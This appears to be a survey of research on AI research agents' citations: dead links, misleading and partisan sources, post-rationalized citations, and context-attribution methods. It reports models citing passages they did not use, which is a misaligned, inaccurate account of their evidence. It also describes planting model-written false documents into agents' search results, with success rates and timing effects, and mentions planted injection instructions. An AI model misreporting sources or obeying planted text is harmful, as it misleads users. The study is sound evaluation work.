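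Dead links are at least easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a link-checking tool and let them correct their own answers to 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The smaller GPT-5-nano kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected, and 7.5% of its links were still dead at the end. For 10–20% of links, the tool could not determine whether the page was live, often because the website blocked automated visits. The tool also doesn't check whether a page supports the claim, so a model can still replace a dead link with a live one that does not back it.

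### Correct citations of bad sources

Recall and precision don't measure whether the source is correct, so even the outdated reply "No [P2]" would score 1 on both. On the open web, someone may have written the bad source to mislead.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested how agents handle such pages. For each of 100 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, they chose a false conclusion and had a model write documents supporting it, in the style of a research paper, news article, blog or social media post. They added these documents to the search results of two open-source research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B or Intern-S1-Pro. They counted a report as misled only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own.

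No report reached the false conclusion without the planted documents, but 54.7% did with one. Adding more made little difference, and the rate peaked at 61.0% with three. Presentation mattered more than quantity, with documents styled as research papers misleading the agents in 61.0% of cases and social media posts in 37.5%. Timing mattered most. A document that arrived just before the agent wrote its report misled it 85.5% of the time, compared with 40.5% for one present from the start. The earlier documents probably succeeded less often because later searches could turn up better evidence.

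Agents adopted the conclusions of misleading documents even though their underlying models could identify those documents as false when asked directly. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with search access, including the three that ran the agents, had all identified as misleading. Telling DeerFlow to verify its evidence, or having a second agent check the finished report, usually helped, but many reports still contained the false conclusions. With both defences in place, 15% to 62% of reports did, depending on the model.

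These rates apply once an agent has encountered such documents and do not estimate how often that happens. The researchers inserted the documents into the search results, whereas a real misleading page would have to rank well enough to appear there. They also tested Google's Gemini Deep Research by supplying the documents through its interface for local sources. One document misled it in 27% of cases and three documents in 54%, but documents from low-authority institutions misled it in only 8%. An agent may reasonably trust files from its user more, so the result may not apply to pages it finds itself.

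In September, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, audited seven chatbots' answers about the 2026 US midterm elections. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site designed to look like a local newspaper, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. The rate of citing such sites was 70.8% for ChatGPT, 54.2% each for Copilot and Perplexity, 50% for Claude, 41.7% for Gemini, 37.5% for Meta AI and 29.2% for Grok.

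If each chatbot answered the same number of prompts, each gave 24 answers, and the gap between ChatGPT and Copilot is four answers. NewsGuard selected the twelve such sites that the prompts involved, so the rates may be higher than for election questions in general. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem, because it sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. A partisan site can still report a fact correctly, but readers lose a reason for caution when a link labelled "The Alaska Independent" does not show that a political media group is behind the site, and they may not find out even if they open the link.

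Some sites now seem to exist mainly for chatbots to cite. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, discusses the Ballot Brief, an election guide that one man built with AI and controls. He quotes tests by The Washington Post in which ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its election answers and Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on established voter guides from nonprofit groups, but in a second round of tests it frequently linked to the Ballot Brief. If an agent passes a source check, that result may therefore be out of date a month later.

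An agent's citations depend heavily on what its search engine returns. Amani and colleagues found that Reddit and YouTube dominated the results for ChatGPT and Grok, but not those for Claude. Agents tended to cite the sites in their results that rank higher on Tranco, a list of popular websites. Amani and colleagues call these sites more authoritative, but popularity is a weak guide to reliability. Search companies can do more to filter what reaches the agent. Huo (2026) reports in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that ChatGPT's answers drew on a group of sites of unknown origin that Google's products avoided promoting.

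Chatbots can handle bad sources better than search engines do. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared the two in a test run with NewsGuard. A chatbot failed if, for example, it repeated a false story as true or left a false premise in the question unchallenged. A search engine failed only if all the relevant links on its first page gave false information. The chatbots failed less often, despite this lenient standard for search engines. They cited state-controlled and state-aligned outlets about as often as the search engines linked to them, so their advantage probably came from how they used their sources.

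## Did the agent use the sources it cites?

The FAQ supports the HR agent's answer, but the agent may have already had the answer and added the citation afterward. Few researchers have tested for this, and they mostly gave open models a fixed set of passages instead of letting them search.

### What makes a citation faithful

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for a faithful citation. The model must have retrieved the document, and the document must both support the claim and have causally affected it. A claim here is the full meaning behind the words that carry the citation. In one example, a model attaches a source to the word "tallest", but the claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world.

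In another example, someone asks for the capital of Germany, and the search returns one document stating that the capital is Berlin and another praising Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the document about the capital. The citation is faithful if the model took the answer from that document, and post-rationalized if it already knew the answer and picked the document because it matched. The answer and the citation marker are identical in both cases, so a reader can't tell which happened by comparing the answer with the document. The reader would notice a problem only if the model cited the nightlife document, which mentions Berlin but doesn't support the claim.

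The causal condition is difficult to test because more than one source can be sufficient for an answer, as P1 and P3 each are for the 5-day rule. Wallat and colleagues allow for this. If the relevant information in a cited document is altered, they expect a faithful model either to change its statement or to reach the same statement by another route. They thought current techniques couldn't show enough of the model's internal processing to check the route, so they tested a simpler requirement, that adding irrelevant material should not change the citations if the answer stays the same.

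### The planting test

The test used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write cited answers. Wallat and colleagues gave it real users' questions from the NaturalQuestions dataset, each with five Wikipedia passages. They then copied a cited phrase, usually only a few words long, from the model's answer into a passage that the model had not cited for that phrase. They ran the model again and checked its citations.

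For example, when asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited passages 1 and 2. The researchers then added his name to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. When the model answered again, it cited the Nixon passage as well as passages 1 and 2.

The results depended on where the researchers planted the phrase:

| Passage that received the phrase | Share of runs in which the model cited it |
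|---|---|
| Random passage from another question | 12% (116 of 936) |
| Passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% (273 of 476) |
| Passage the model had cited for a different statement | 55% (290 of 525) |

The 57% in the abstract's claim that "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness" is the share of planted passages that were cited. The experiment did not measure how many ordinary citations were unfaithful. The figure also leaves out the runs in which the original phrase did not reappear in the new answer, about a third of the total. If those runs count as cases where the planting failed, the three rates fall to 9%, 39% and 35%. Command R+ also cited an average of three of the five passages for each statement, so it could cite the planted passage without dropping a good source, as it did in the *Rocky* example.

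A planted passage might contain enough information to support the claim. To check this, Wallat and colleagues took the cases where the model had cited a planted passage and gave the model only that passage. The original phrase reappeared in 14–21% of cases, compared with at least 30% when the model received the passages it had originally cited. They had expected a much larger gap, with a rate near zero for planted passages. The low rate for the original passages may mean that some of the original citations were unfaithful, or that the model's wording changes easily with its context.

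### Adding a control

Any edit to the context might shift the citations, whatever words it adds. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, therefore compared each planted run with a control run that had the same passages but no planted words:

$$\text{effect of planting} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{control})$$

Khan and Bhuyan used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and roughly 500 questions from each of four datasets. The model had to end every sentence with exactly one citation, so it could cite the planted passage only by dropping the original source. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the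 cartoon, although the Ledger article was still in its context.

When the researchers add words to an uncited passage that is already in the context, the control rate is zero by design. Removing the words restores the original context exactly, and the model would repeat its original answer and citations because it always chose the most probable next word. When the researchers instead swap in a passage from another question, the model might cite the new passage even without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan found that this happened in only 17 of 7,625 control runs.

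The control can cancel the whole effect for passages that the answer already cited elsewhere. If any citation to the passage counts, the effect of planting is negative. The model cited the planted passage in 79–90% of runs, which would look like extreme post-rationalization without the control, but it cited the same passages in 100% of the control runs because Khan and Bhuyan had chosen passages that already had a citation. If only a citation on the sentence that supplied the planted words counts, the effect is positive, at 11–20 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues also looked at the citation on the specific statement, so this control does not cancel their 55%.

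Khan and Bhuyan's main measure used uncited passages from the same search. They applied it to Qwen2.5-7B and to three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model:

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
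| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

These rates are well below the 57% for Command R+, but the two experiments differ too much to rank the models. Khan and Bhuyan counted every run, including those where the planted words did not reappear, and their one-citation rule made the model choose between citing the planted passage and citing the original source. A model's rate also varies between datasets, and the rates were low on RAGTruth, the only dataset built from general web pages instead of Wikipedia.

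The three agents had been trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, and R-Search was also rewarded for steps in its search. None of the agents cited more faithfully than the original model by this measure. R-Search did worse on all four datasets, although the difference was statistically clear only on RAGTruth, at 3.0 percentage points. The experiment could reliably detect differences of about 7 points, so it could have missed a smaller improvement.

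The lack of progress isn't surprising, since none of these rewards depended on the citations. Khan and Bhuyan propose penalizing a model during training whenever it cites a source because of planted words. That could teach the model to ignore such words without teaching it to cite what it used. The SelfCite reward from Chuang and colleagues comes closer to addressing whether the model used its sources, because it targets the cited text's influence on the answer.

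Khan and Bhuyan also disabled the three agents' search tools and gave every model the same five passages, so that differences in searching would not affect the comparison. The three were therefore not working as agents in this experiment. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. Its rate on that dataset covers only the questions it answered.

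### What a moved citation proves

Khan and Bhuyan describe the cartoon summary as a source that the model did not use. That is probably right, since the model had given the same answer before the summary contained Ledger's name. But the test doesn't establish where the answer came from. The model may have known it already, or it may have read it in the Ledger article and then picked a citation by matching words. In the latter case, the model cited the wrong source, but its answer still came from a retrieved source rather than from memory.

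A model may also have a defensible reason to cite the planted passage. Khan and Bhuyan's prompt told the model to answer using only the passages, and after the edit, the cartoon summary did contain words from the answer. Those words came after a scene with the Joker, so a hurried human reader might also have taken them as support. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but did not check a sample of cases by hand to see how often it applied. Command R+'s citation of the Nixon passage is harder to defend this way. But random passages like that one were cited in only 12% of runs, and the much higher rates came from passages with some connection to the question, where a planted phrase could more easily look like evidence.

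A citation that stays in place doesn't prove faithfulness either. A model could answer every question from its weights, then read the passages carefully for support and cite the Ledger article each time. It would pass the planting test perfectly even though every citation was post-rationalized. The rates in the table therefore don't estimate how many citations are unfaithful, and the true share could be higher or lower.

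Suppose an engineer adds "up to 5 days" to the company's parking rules, and the HR agent starts citing the parking rules for its leave answer. She now knows that matching words can determine what the agent cites, but she still doesn't know whether the agent got the figure from the policy, the FAQ or its weights.

### Changing the fact

To find out, she could change the 5 days to 8 in both P1 and P3 and ask again. If the agent answers "8", it followed the documents. If it still answers "5", the figure probably came from its weights. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) ran this test on six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. It used factual questions and replaced each chosen value, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in the passages.

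When Qwen2.5-7B received passages that dated the Seljuk Empire to 1866, it wrote that the empire began in 1037 and cited two of those passages. When the passages gave the iPhone's release year as 1967, it repeated that year. The models kept the original value in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases the test could decide. Among the Qwen models, the rate rose with size, from 1.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the largest, but Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, at 15.7%. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89–100% of the answers that kept the original value still had a citation.

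The test also shows that a model can follow the passages it is given even when it can produce a different answer without them. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages in 220 cases, but in 191 of them it followed the altered passages. Larger models may behave differently, and Abbas and colleagues did not test any above 14 billion parameters.

Altering a fact in a source is not quite a neutral test of whether a model uses that source, because the model may have good reason to reject the change. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, Qwen2.5-7B kept the original dates in 4.6% of cases. When they moved dates by 120 to 200 years, it kept them in 16.3%. The model might have used the same passages if their dates had been plausible. The researchers describe the measure as resistance to contradicting evidence. In about a quarter of Qwen2.5-14B's records, the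 answer included the altered value, the value from the model's memory and a comment that the source seemed wrong. The researchers counted these answers as coming from the passages, although the model had evidently used its memory too. Leaving them out would raise the rate at which Qwen2.5-14B kept the original value from 13.3% to 20.0%.

Small mistakes in the editing can have large effects. Abbas and colleagues first changed the passages' text but not their titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could then contain the year 2029, and a model that read 2016 in the title appeared to be answering from memory. Correcting this cut the rate of answers that appeared to come from memory from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B.

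Abbas and colleagues also tried to identify which answers came from memory, using small models that judge whether a passage implies a statement. These checkers did no better than chance. The researchers conclude that checking support cannot reveal post-rationalization, because the model picks a source that agrees with its answer. That conclusion is true by definition in ordinary use, where the document does agree. But in their experiment, the altered passages contradicted the answers from memory, so the checkers should have noticed that the dates differed. Their failure suggests that they were bad at checking support.

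### Inside the model

Tests that change the input can only suggest how a model chooses its citations. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the process inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They told the model to cite the document if it was relevant and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation. They then asked for the capital of Uganda and started the model's answer with "The capital of Uganda is".

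Van Dort and Heuss ran each question twice, once with a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an irrelevant one, a sentence of the same form about something else. After writing "Kampala", the model could continue with an opening bracket, which starts a citation, or with a full stop. They selected examples where the model was clearly more likely to write the bracket with the relevant document and the full stop with the irrelevant one.

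They then used activation patching to find the parts of the model responsible for the difference. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the numbers it computes along the way are called activations. Activation patching copies some of these numbers from one run into the other, leaves the rest of the input unchanged and measures how the output changes. If *D* is the model's preference for the bracket over the full stop, the effect of a patch from the relevant run into the irrelevant one is

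$$\text{score} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{irrelevant}}}{D_{\text{relevant}} - D_{\text{irrelevant}}}$$

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the preference for a citation.

The decision appeared to begin with the name "Uganda". An early layer processed the name in the document, and the resulting signal reached the same name in the question. Swapping the activations at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. Because the question was identical in both runs, those activations must have carried information from the document, apparently that the same name had occurred there.

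Many components in the middle layers then contributed to the decision, including attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Disrupting one head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour, while restoring a single head typically recovered only 10–30%. Van Dort and Heuss infer that several conditions must all hold before the model adds a citation.

They tested this account by strengthening or weakening the components they had found:

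- Multiplying the outputs of components that promoted citation by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers.
- Multiplying the outputs of components that citation depended on by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations, with a small loss of accuracy.
- On 6,808 harder questions from HotpotQA, which require several documents, strengthening the components raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%.

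These changes show that the components affect citation and don't just correlate with it. The HotpotQA result is a large relative gain, but the model still failed almost every time. Controlling whether the model added a citation evidently did little to help it select the right set of documents.

The activations at "Kampala" in the answer were not among the most important, although some of the signals for citation came together there in the later layers. If the citation depended on the model having taken "Kampala" from the document, those activations should have been among the most important. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model may select a citation in parallel with its answer, largely by matching names. In the HR agent, a similar process could produce "[P3]" because the question and the FAQ both mention carrying over leave, even if the 5 days came from somewhere else.

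The design of the experiment may have made name matching look more important than it is. The irrelevant documents had the same form as the relevant ones but concerned other subjects, so a match between names was one of the few differences the method could detect. A document about Uganda that did not name its capital would have tested whether the model also checks that a source answers the question. Van Dort and Heuss also did not trace how the model produced the answer, so they could not determine how many components answering and citing share. Their evidence makes a separate citation process plausible in this 8-billion-parameter model, but it does not prove that the cited document had no part in the answer.

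*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to treat every contribution from memory as evidence of an unfaithful citation. The study measured two Llama models' internal activity as they wrote citations in long reports. The feed-forward layers, which researchers associate with stored knowledge, were more active for correct citations than for incorrect ones. Dassen and colleagues suggest that the models were using what they already knew to confirm the documents. However, the study measured whether the citations were correct, not whether the documents influenced the claims.

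A better internal test would compare the process that produces the answer with the process that produces its citation, as Van Dort and Heuss also propose. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) may be a starting point. It reports that a model uses different internal mechanisms when it answers from its weights and when it answers from the context. In the context mechanism, a small set of attention heads also identifies the source text by default. The comparison would need access to the model's activations, which companies do not normally give to users of closed models.

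### Agents that choose their own searches

None of these studies tested the citations of a current frontier agent as it searched the web. The nearest evidence comes from *LiveBrowseComp*, which followed recent agents as they searched a fixed document collection. For every model, more than half of the queries relied on information that had first appeared in the model's reasoning, not in the search results. When a search returned evidence for the correct answer, the agent mentioned it in its reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. An agent can use a document without mentioning it, so the rate of use may be higher.

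In another experiment, the researchers removed every document that supported the correct answer but left the search tool working. The six models solved an average of 26.1% of the questions without any tools but only 6.2% with this search tool, so they missed many questions they could have answered from memory. Some of the remaining documents had been chosen to mislead, which may explain part of the drop. The agents may also have abandoned correct guesses because they could not confirm them.

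This possibility complicates the definition of a faithful citation. Suppose the HR agent guesses 5 days and would have dropped that guess if its search had not found the FAQ. The answer depended on the FAQ even though the figure did not come from it, so the citation seems to meet the condition that the document causally affected the claim. Wallat and colleagues also describe faithfulness as information flowing from the document to the claim, and by that standard the citation is more doubtful. The employee might reasonably care less about this difference than a researcher would, because an agent that drops unconfirmed guesses is checking its answers against its sources.

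Researchers could run both the planting test and the altered-fact test on closed agents, as long as they could edit the search results before the agent reads them. They would have to make each edit consistently across every page the agent might open, since an agent that finds an unaltered copy of a fact could take it from that page instead of from memory. They would also need more control runs, because a web agent may run different searches and cite different pages each time it receives the same question, whereas Khan and Bhuyan could rely on their model to repeat its answer when nothing had changed.

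## Can a source's influence be measured without asking the agent?

Context attribution measures how much each part of the context changed the answer, without relying on citations, which are the agent's own statements about its sources. The planting and altered-fact tests edited passages to measure how a model tends to treat its sources, whereas context attribution is meant to explain one particular answer. Its simplest form is to delete a passage and recalculate the probability of the same answer.

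### Removing one document at a time

A language model assigns a probability to every word it could write next. An engineer can therefore take an answer that the agent has already given, feed it back word by word and calculate how probable that exact answer was. She then deletes one passage and repeats the calculation. The difference is the passage's leave-one-out score. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write it with logarithms, for a response *R*, a question *Q*, a context *C* and a source *sᵢ*:

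$$\text{score}(s_i) = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\})$$

Plain probabilities make the arithmetic easier to follow in the leave case. In the earlier version of that case, the answer depended on the FAQ alone. Suppose now that either of the two documents with the 5-day rule is enough, and that the engineer measures the probability of "yes" for every combination of documents:

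| Documents in the context | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| P1 (current policy) | 0.94 |
| P2 (old policy) | 0.10 |
| P3 (FAQ) | 0.95 |
| P1 and P2 | 0.94 |
| P1 and P3 | 0.96 |
| P2 and P3 | 0.93 |
| All three | 0.95 |

Removing P1 from the full set lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.93, so P1 scores 0.02. P3 scores 0.01, and P2 scores −0.01 because "yes" becomes slightly more likely without it. P1 and P3 score low because each makes up for the absence of the other. Removing both lowers the probability to 0.10, a loss of 0.85, so it would be wrong to conclude from the individual scores that none of the documents mattered.

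The leave-one-out score shows only whether the agent would have answered differently without this one document. An HR department that wants to delete its FAQ can rely on it, but it would be wrong to conclude from the three low scores that the agent ignored its documents. Whenever several pages repeat a fact, each can score low, so a well-documented answer may have no single influential source.

### Sharing the credit

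Shapley values, which come from game theory, handle this better. The engineer imagines adding the documents one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each document changes the probability when added.

Three documents can arrive in six orders. P1 comes first in two of them and raises the probability by 0.64 each time. In one order it comes second, after P2, and raises the probability by 0.84. In another it comes second, after P3, and raises it by 0.01. In the remaining two it comes last and raises it by 0.02 each time. The average increase over the six orders is about 0.36.

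| Document | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| P2 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| P3 | 0.01 | 0.36 |

The Shapley values add up to 0.65, the difference between the probability of "yes" with all the documents (0.95) and with none (0.30). *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) uses the same property to divide credit among search systems. The other 0.30 isn't credited to any document, because the model would answer "yes" with that probability without any of them.

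Shapley values have their own weakness, because they average over situations that never occurred. Nearly all of P2's −0.07 comes from the orders in which it arrives first and lowers the probability from 0.30 to 0.10. In the actual run, the agent had all three documents, and P2 made almost no difference. The equal scores for P1 and P3 show that the two documents are interchangeable, but not which one the agent used or whether it drew on both equally. A model that used only the first relevant document it read could produce the same scores.

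They also require a lot of computation. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) defines a Shapley value for each document and each word of the answer, but the number of combinations doubles with every added document, so three documents require 8 measurements and 20 require more than a million.

### Estimating influence from random removals

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tests a small random sample of combinations instead. It splits the context into sentences, keeps or drops each one at random, and calculates the probability *p* of the original answer. After repeating this a few dozen times, it fits a linear model to the results:

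$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \cdots + w_d v_d$$

Here *vᵢ* is 1 if sentence *i* was present and 0 if it was not, and the fitted weight *wᵢ* is the sentence's score. Only a few sentences usually matter to a statement, so the fitting procedure penalizes nonzero weights, which is why a few dozen removals can be enough. In one example, ContextCite used 32 removals to score 98 sentences, whereas leave-one-out would have needed 98. In tests on question answering and news summaries with two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, ContextCite with 32 removals matched or beat simpler methods based on attention, gradients and text similarity.

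Removing documents at random helps with redundant sources because it sometimes removes P1 and P3 together. If the engineer fits a linear model to her eight probabilities, P1 and P3 each get a weight of 0.38 and P2 gets −0.06, close to the Shapley values. But the model predicts a probability of 1.11 when all three documents are present. ContextCite uses a log scale to rule out impossible probabilities, but its linear model still wrongly assumes that the second copy of a rule adds as much as the first.

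How well attribution methods predict the effect of removing parts of the context depends on the material. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compared predicted effects of random removals with actual ones, using a rank correlation where 1 means perfect agreement. For Qwen3-32B, ContextCite scored 0.90 on questions about single Wikipedia articles, 0.85 on news summaries and 0.77 on HotpotQA's multi-document questions. AttriBoT scored almost as well, at 0.88, 0.84 and 0.75. TokenShapley, which uses the model's internal representations instead of the answer's probability, scored only 0.46, 0.33 and 0.11. Trinh and colleagues point out that this test favours ContextCite, because its linear model is fitted to the same kind of random removal.

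### Cheaper estimates

Even 32 extra passes through a large model add a lot of computation to every answer. AttriBoT combines several shortcuts for estimating leave-one-out scores. It reuses calculations for the text before the deleted passage, which makes the process about 1.6 times faster. It removes whole paragraphs first and tests individual sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. It can also have a smaller model from the same family score the large model's answer. On HotpotQA, the scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a 0.94 correlation with those from the 70-billion-parameter model that wrote the answers, and even a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88. Together, the shortcuts can make the calculation more than 300 times faster, so that explaining an answer takes about a thirtieth as long as writing it.

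AttriBoT aims to reproduce leave-one-out scores, so it also gives low scores to sources that repeat the same fact. In the leave case, even perfect estimates would be 0.02 for P1 and 0.01 for P3. Testing paragraphs first could make this problem worse, because two paragraphs containing the same fact could both score close to zero, and AttriBoT might discard them before testing their sentences.

Other methods don't remove any text. A gradient measures how much a tiny change to an input word would alter the answer's probability, and a single backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all the words. Attention weights take even less computation to obtain, because the model already computes them to determine how much to draw on each earlier word as it writes the next. Averaging them over all attention heads gives good scores for some models and poor ones for others, apparently because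 the heads do different jobs.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, therefore developed AT2, a method that learns how much weight to give each attention head. They ran 32 random removals on each of 2,000 examples, about 64,000 passes in total, and weighted each head by how well its attention predicted the effects of the removals. After this training, scoring a new answer took less than half the time of one pass, with accuracy comparable to methods that need at least 32 passes. The learned weights also worked on tasks not used in training. AT2 still adds up a separate score for each source, so it can't represent two documents that substitute for each other.

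None of these shortcuts guarantees its accuracy. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, offer a guarantee under one condition. They gradually fade parts of the context by reducing the attention they receive, and the condition is that the more complex combined effects of this fading shrink quickly. The number of model evaluations then depends on the accuracy required and not on the length of the context. To estimate every leave-one-out value with an error of about ε, the method needs on the order of

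$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

evaluations. Liaw and colleagues also proved that no method with the same kind of access can do substantially better. Their only experiment used a 1-billion-parameter model and one prompt with 12 passages, for which they acknowledge that removing each passage in turn might be faster. The result is promising for very long contexts, but nobody has yet shown that the condition holds there.

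### When the model already knows the answer

A low score can mean that a passage is irrelevant, that another passage repeats it, or that the model had already learned the same information in training. Suppose the HR model had answered "yes" with a probability of 0.94 without any documents. Even removing P1 and P3 together might then have little effect, although both state the rule correctly.

Trinh and colleagues tested this by controlling what a model knew. They trained three open models on one set of cybersecurity documents and held back another. They gave the models questions with six passages, three from each set. After training, removal-based scores tended to fall, and the ranking of the passages changed considerably. Agreement between the rankings before and after training was 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical.

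Four attribution methods were also adapted to judge whether each passage came from the training set or was new to the model. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Trinh and colleagues describe these scores as unfaithful, but that seems too strong for the falling scores. If a model has learned a fact, deleting a passage that states it has less effect on the answer, so the lower score is accurate. The chance-level result is also open to question, because the labels were based on which set a passage came from, not on whether the model had learned its contents or used them in its answer. Still, the experiment gives good reason not to treat a low score as evidence that an answer came from the model's weights.

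### Tracing an answer to its training data

If the 5-day figure did come from the weights, the next place to look is the model's training data. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the training data of the institute's open OLMo models for word-for-word matches with an answer. A user can click on a phrase and see training documents that contain it. This is possible only because the institute publishes its training data, unlike the companies behind the leading closed models.

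A match proves that the phrase was in the training data, but not that the document containing it caused the answer. "Up to 5 days" must appear in thousands of leave policies, and the model may have learned the figure from other pages that word it differently. *LMLineage* (2026) has the same problem with an agent's context. Its question is "which input sentences caused which output sentences?", but its method, much like late citation, is to find the input text most similar to each output sentence.

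Influence estimation tries to establish whether a training document caused an answer. As Liu, Kandpal and Raffel note, testing this directly would require retraining the model without each document in turn, so researchers use approximations. One of these, influence functions, compares how training on the document and training on the answer would each change the model's weights. Even efficient versions require a lot of computation for large models, and other researchers have questioned their reliability.

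Text similarity is a poor guide to influence. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) tested how well similarity scores from a standard text-comparison model predicted the effects of training data. The model's average score across four datasets was 7.65, using the same kind of rank correlation as Trinh and colleagues but apparently scaled so that 100 is perfect. Training the model specifically to predict influence, and changing how it combined the effects of several examples, raised the score to about 26, a clear improvement but still far from reliable.

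Redundant sources are also a much bigger problem with training data. If thousands of training pages mention a 5-day limit, removing any one of them would change almost nothing. Each page's true influence could be close to zero even though together they produced the answer.

### What removal can't settle

Deleting text can create an input unlike anything the agent would normally see. If the FAQ said "up to 5 days, as explained above" and the engineer deleted the policy above it, the model might react to the broken reference as well as to the missing rule. Methods also remove text in different ways. ContextCite deletes the words, AT2 stops the model from attending to them, and Liaw and colleagues reduce their weight gradually. Liaw and colleagues say that researchers have not agreed on how to implement this fading, and that not every version satisfies their condition. A sensible check is to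 replace the passage with neutral text of the same length and see whether the score stays about the same.

The score also depends on the exact wording of the answer. Without the FAQ, the model might answer "You may carry over five days" instead of "Yes, up to 5 days". The probability of the original sentence would fall sharply, even though both answers tell the employee the same thing.

Many providers of closed models do not reveal these probabilities, so the engineer would have to run the agent repeatedly and count how often it answers "yes". With 100 runs per combination, an estimate of a true rate of 0.95 would typically be off by about 0.02 by chance, which is as large as P1's entire leave-one-out score. But the loss of 0.85 from removing both documents would be obvious after a few runs. van Dort and Heuss avoided broken text by patching activations inside the model, but that requires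 even more access.

A source can also influence an answer without supporting it. If a model misreads a policy and gives a wrong answer, a good attribution method would still point to that policy. The most influential text may even be malicious. The ContextCite paper reports that when documents contained instructions planted to take control of a model's answer, the method ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. This makes attribution useful for finding such attacks, but a product that cited the top-scoring passage would be presenting the attacker's text as evidence.

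The two kinds of evidence work well together. In another experiment, ContextCite selected the sentences that most influenced Llama-3-8B's answer, and the model then judged whether they supported that answer. The model recognized its correct answers substantially better this way than when it checked them against the whole context.

### When a page changes the next search

Everything so far treats the context as a fixed set of documents, but an agent builds its context as it works. Suppose the HR agent's first search returns only the old policy, marked "replaced in January 2026". The agent searches for the new policy, finds it and answers "yes". If the engineer deletes the old policy from the final context, the new one is still there and the answer stays the same. The old policy therefore scores close to zero, even though the agent would not have searched for the new one without it.

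Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, account for the order of events by revealing an agent's history to the model one step at a time and measuring how much each step raises the probability of the agent's final action. They then score the sentences within the most important steps, using the same comparison that SelfCite uses as a training reward. In one of their eight constructed cases, a financial assistant told to be very frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring step was an earlier message in which the user said that an expensive laptop had paid for itself.

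This amounts to using one of the six orders behind the Shapley values. If the original three leave documents arrive as P1, P2, P3, then P1 gets 0.64 and P3 gets 0.01. In the opposite order, P3 gets 0.65 and P1 gets 0.02. For an agent, the order isn't arbitrary, because the documents did arrive in sequence, but the score shows when the answer became likely, not whether the agent needed that document. The method also leaves the later steps unchanged, so to discover the old policy's role, the engineer would have to apply the method to the second search query instead of the final answer.

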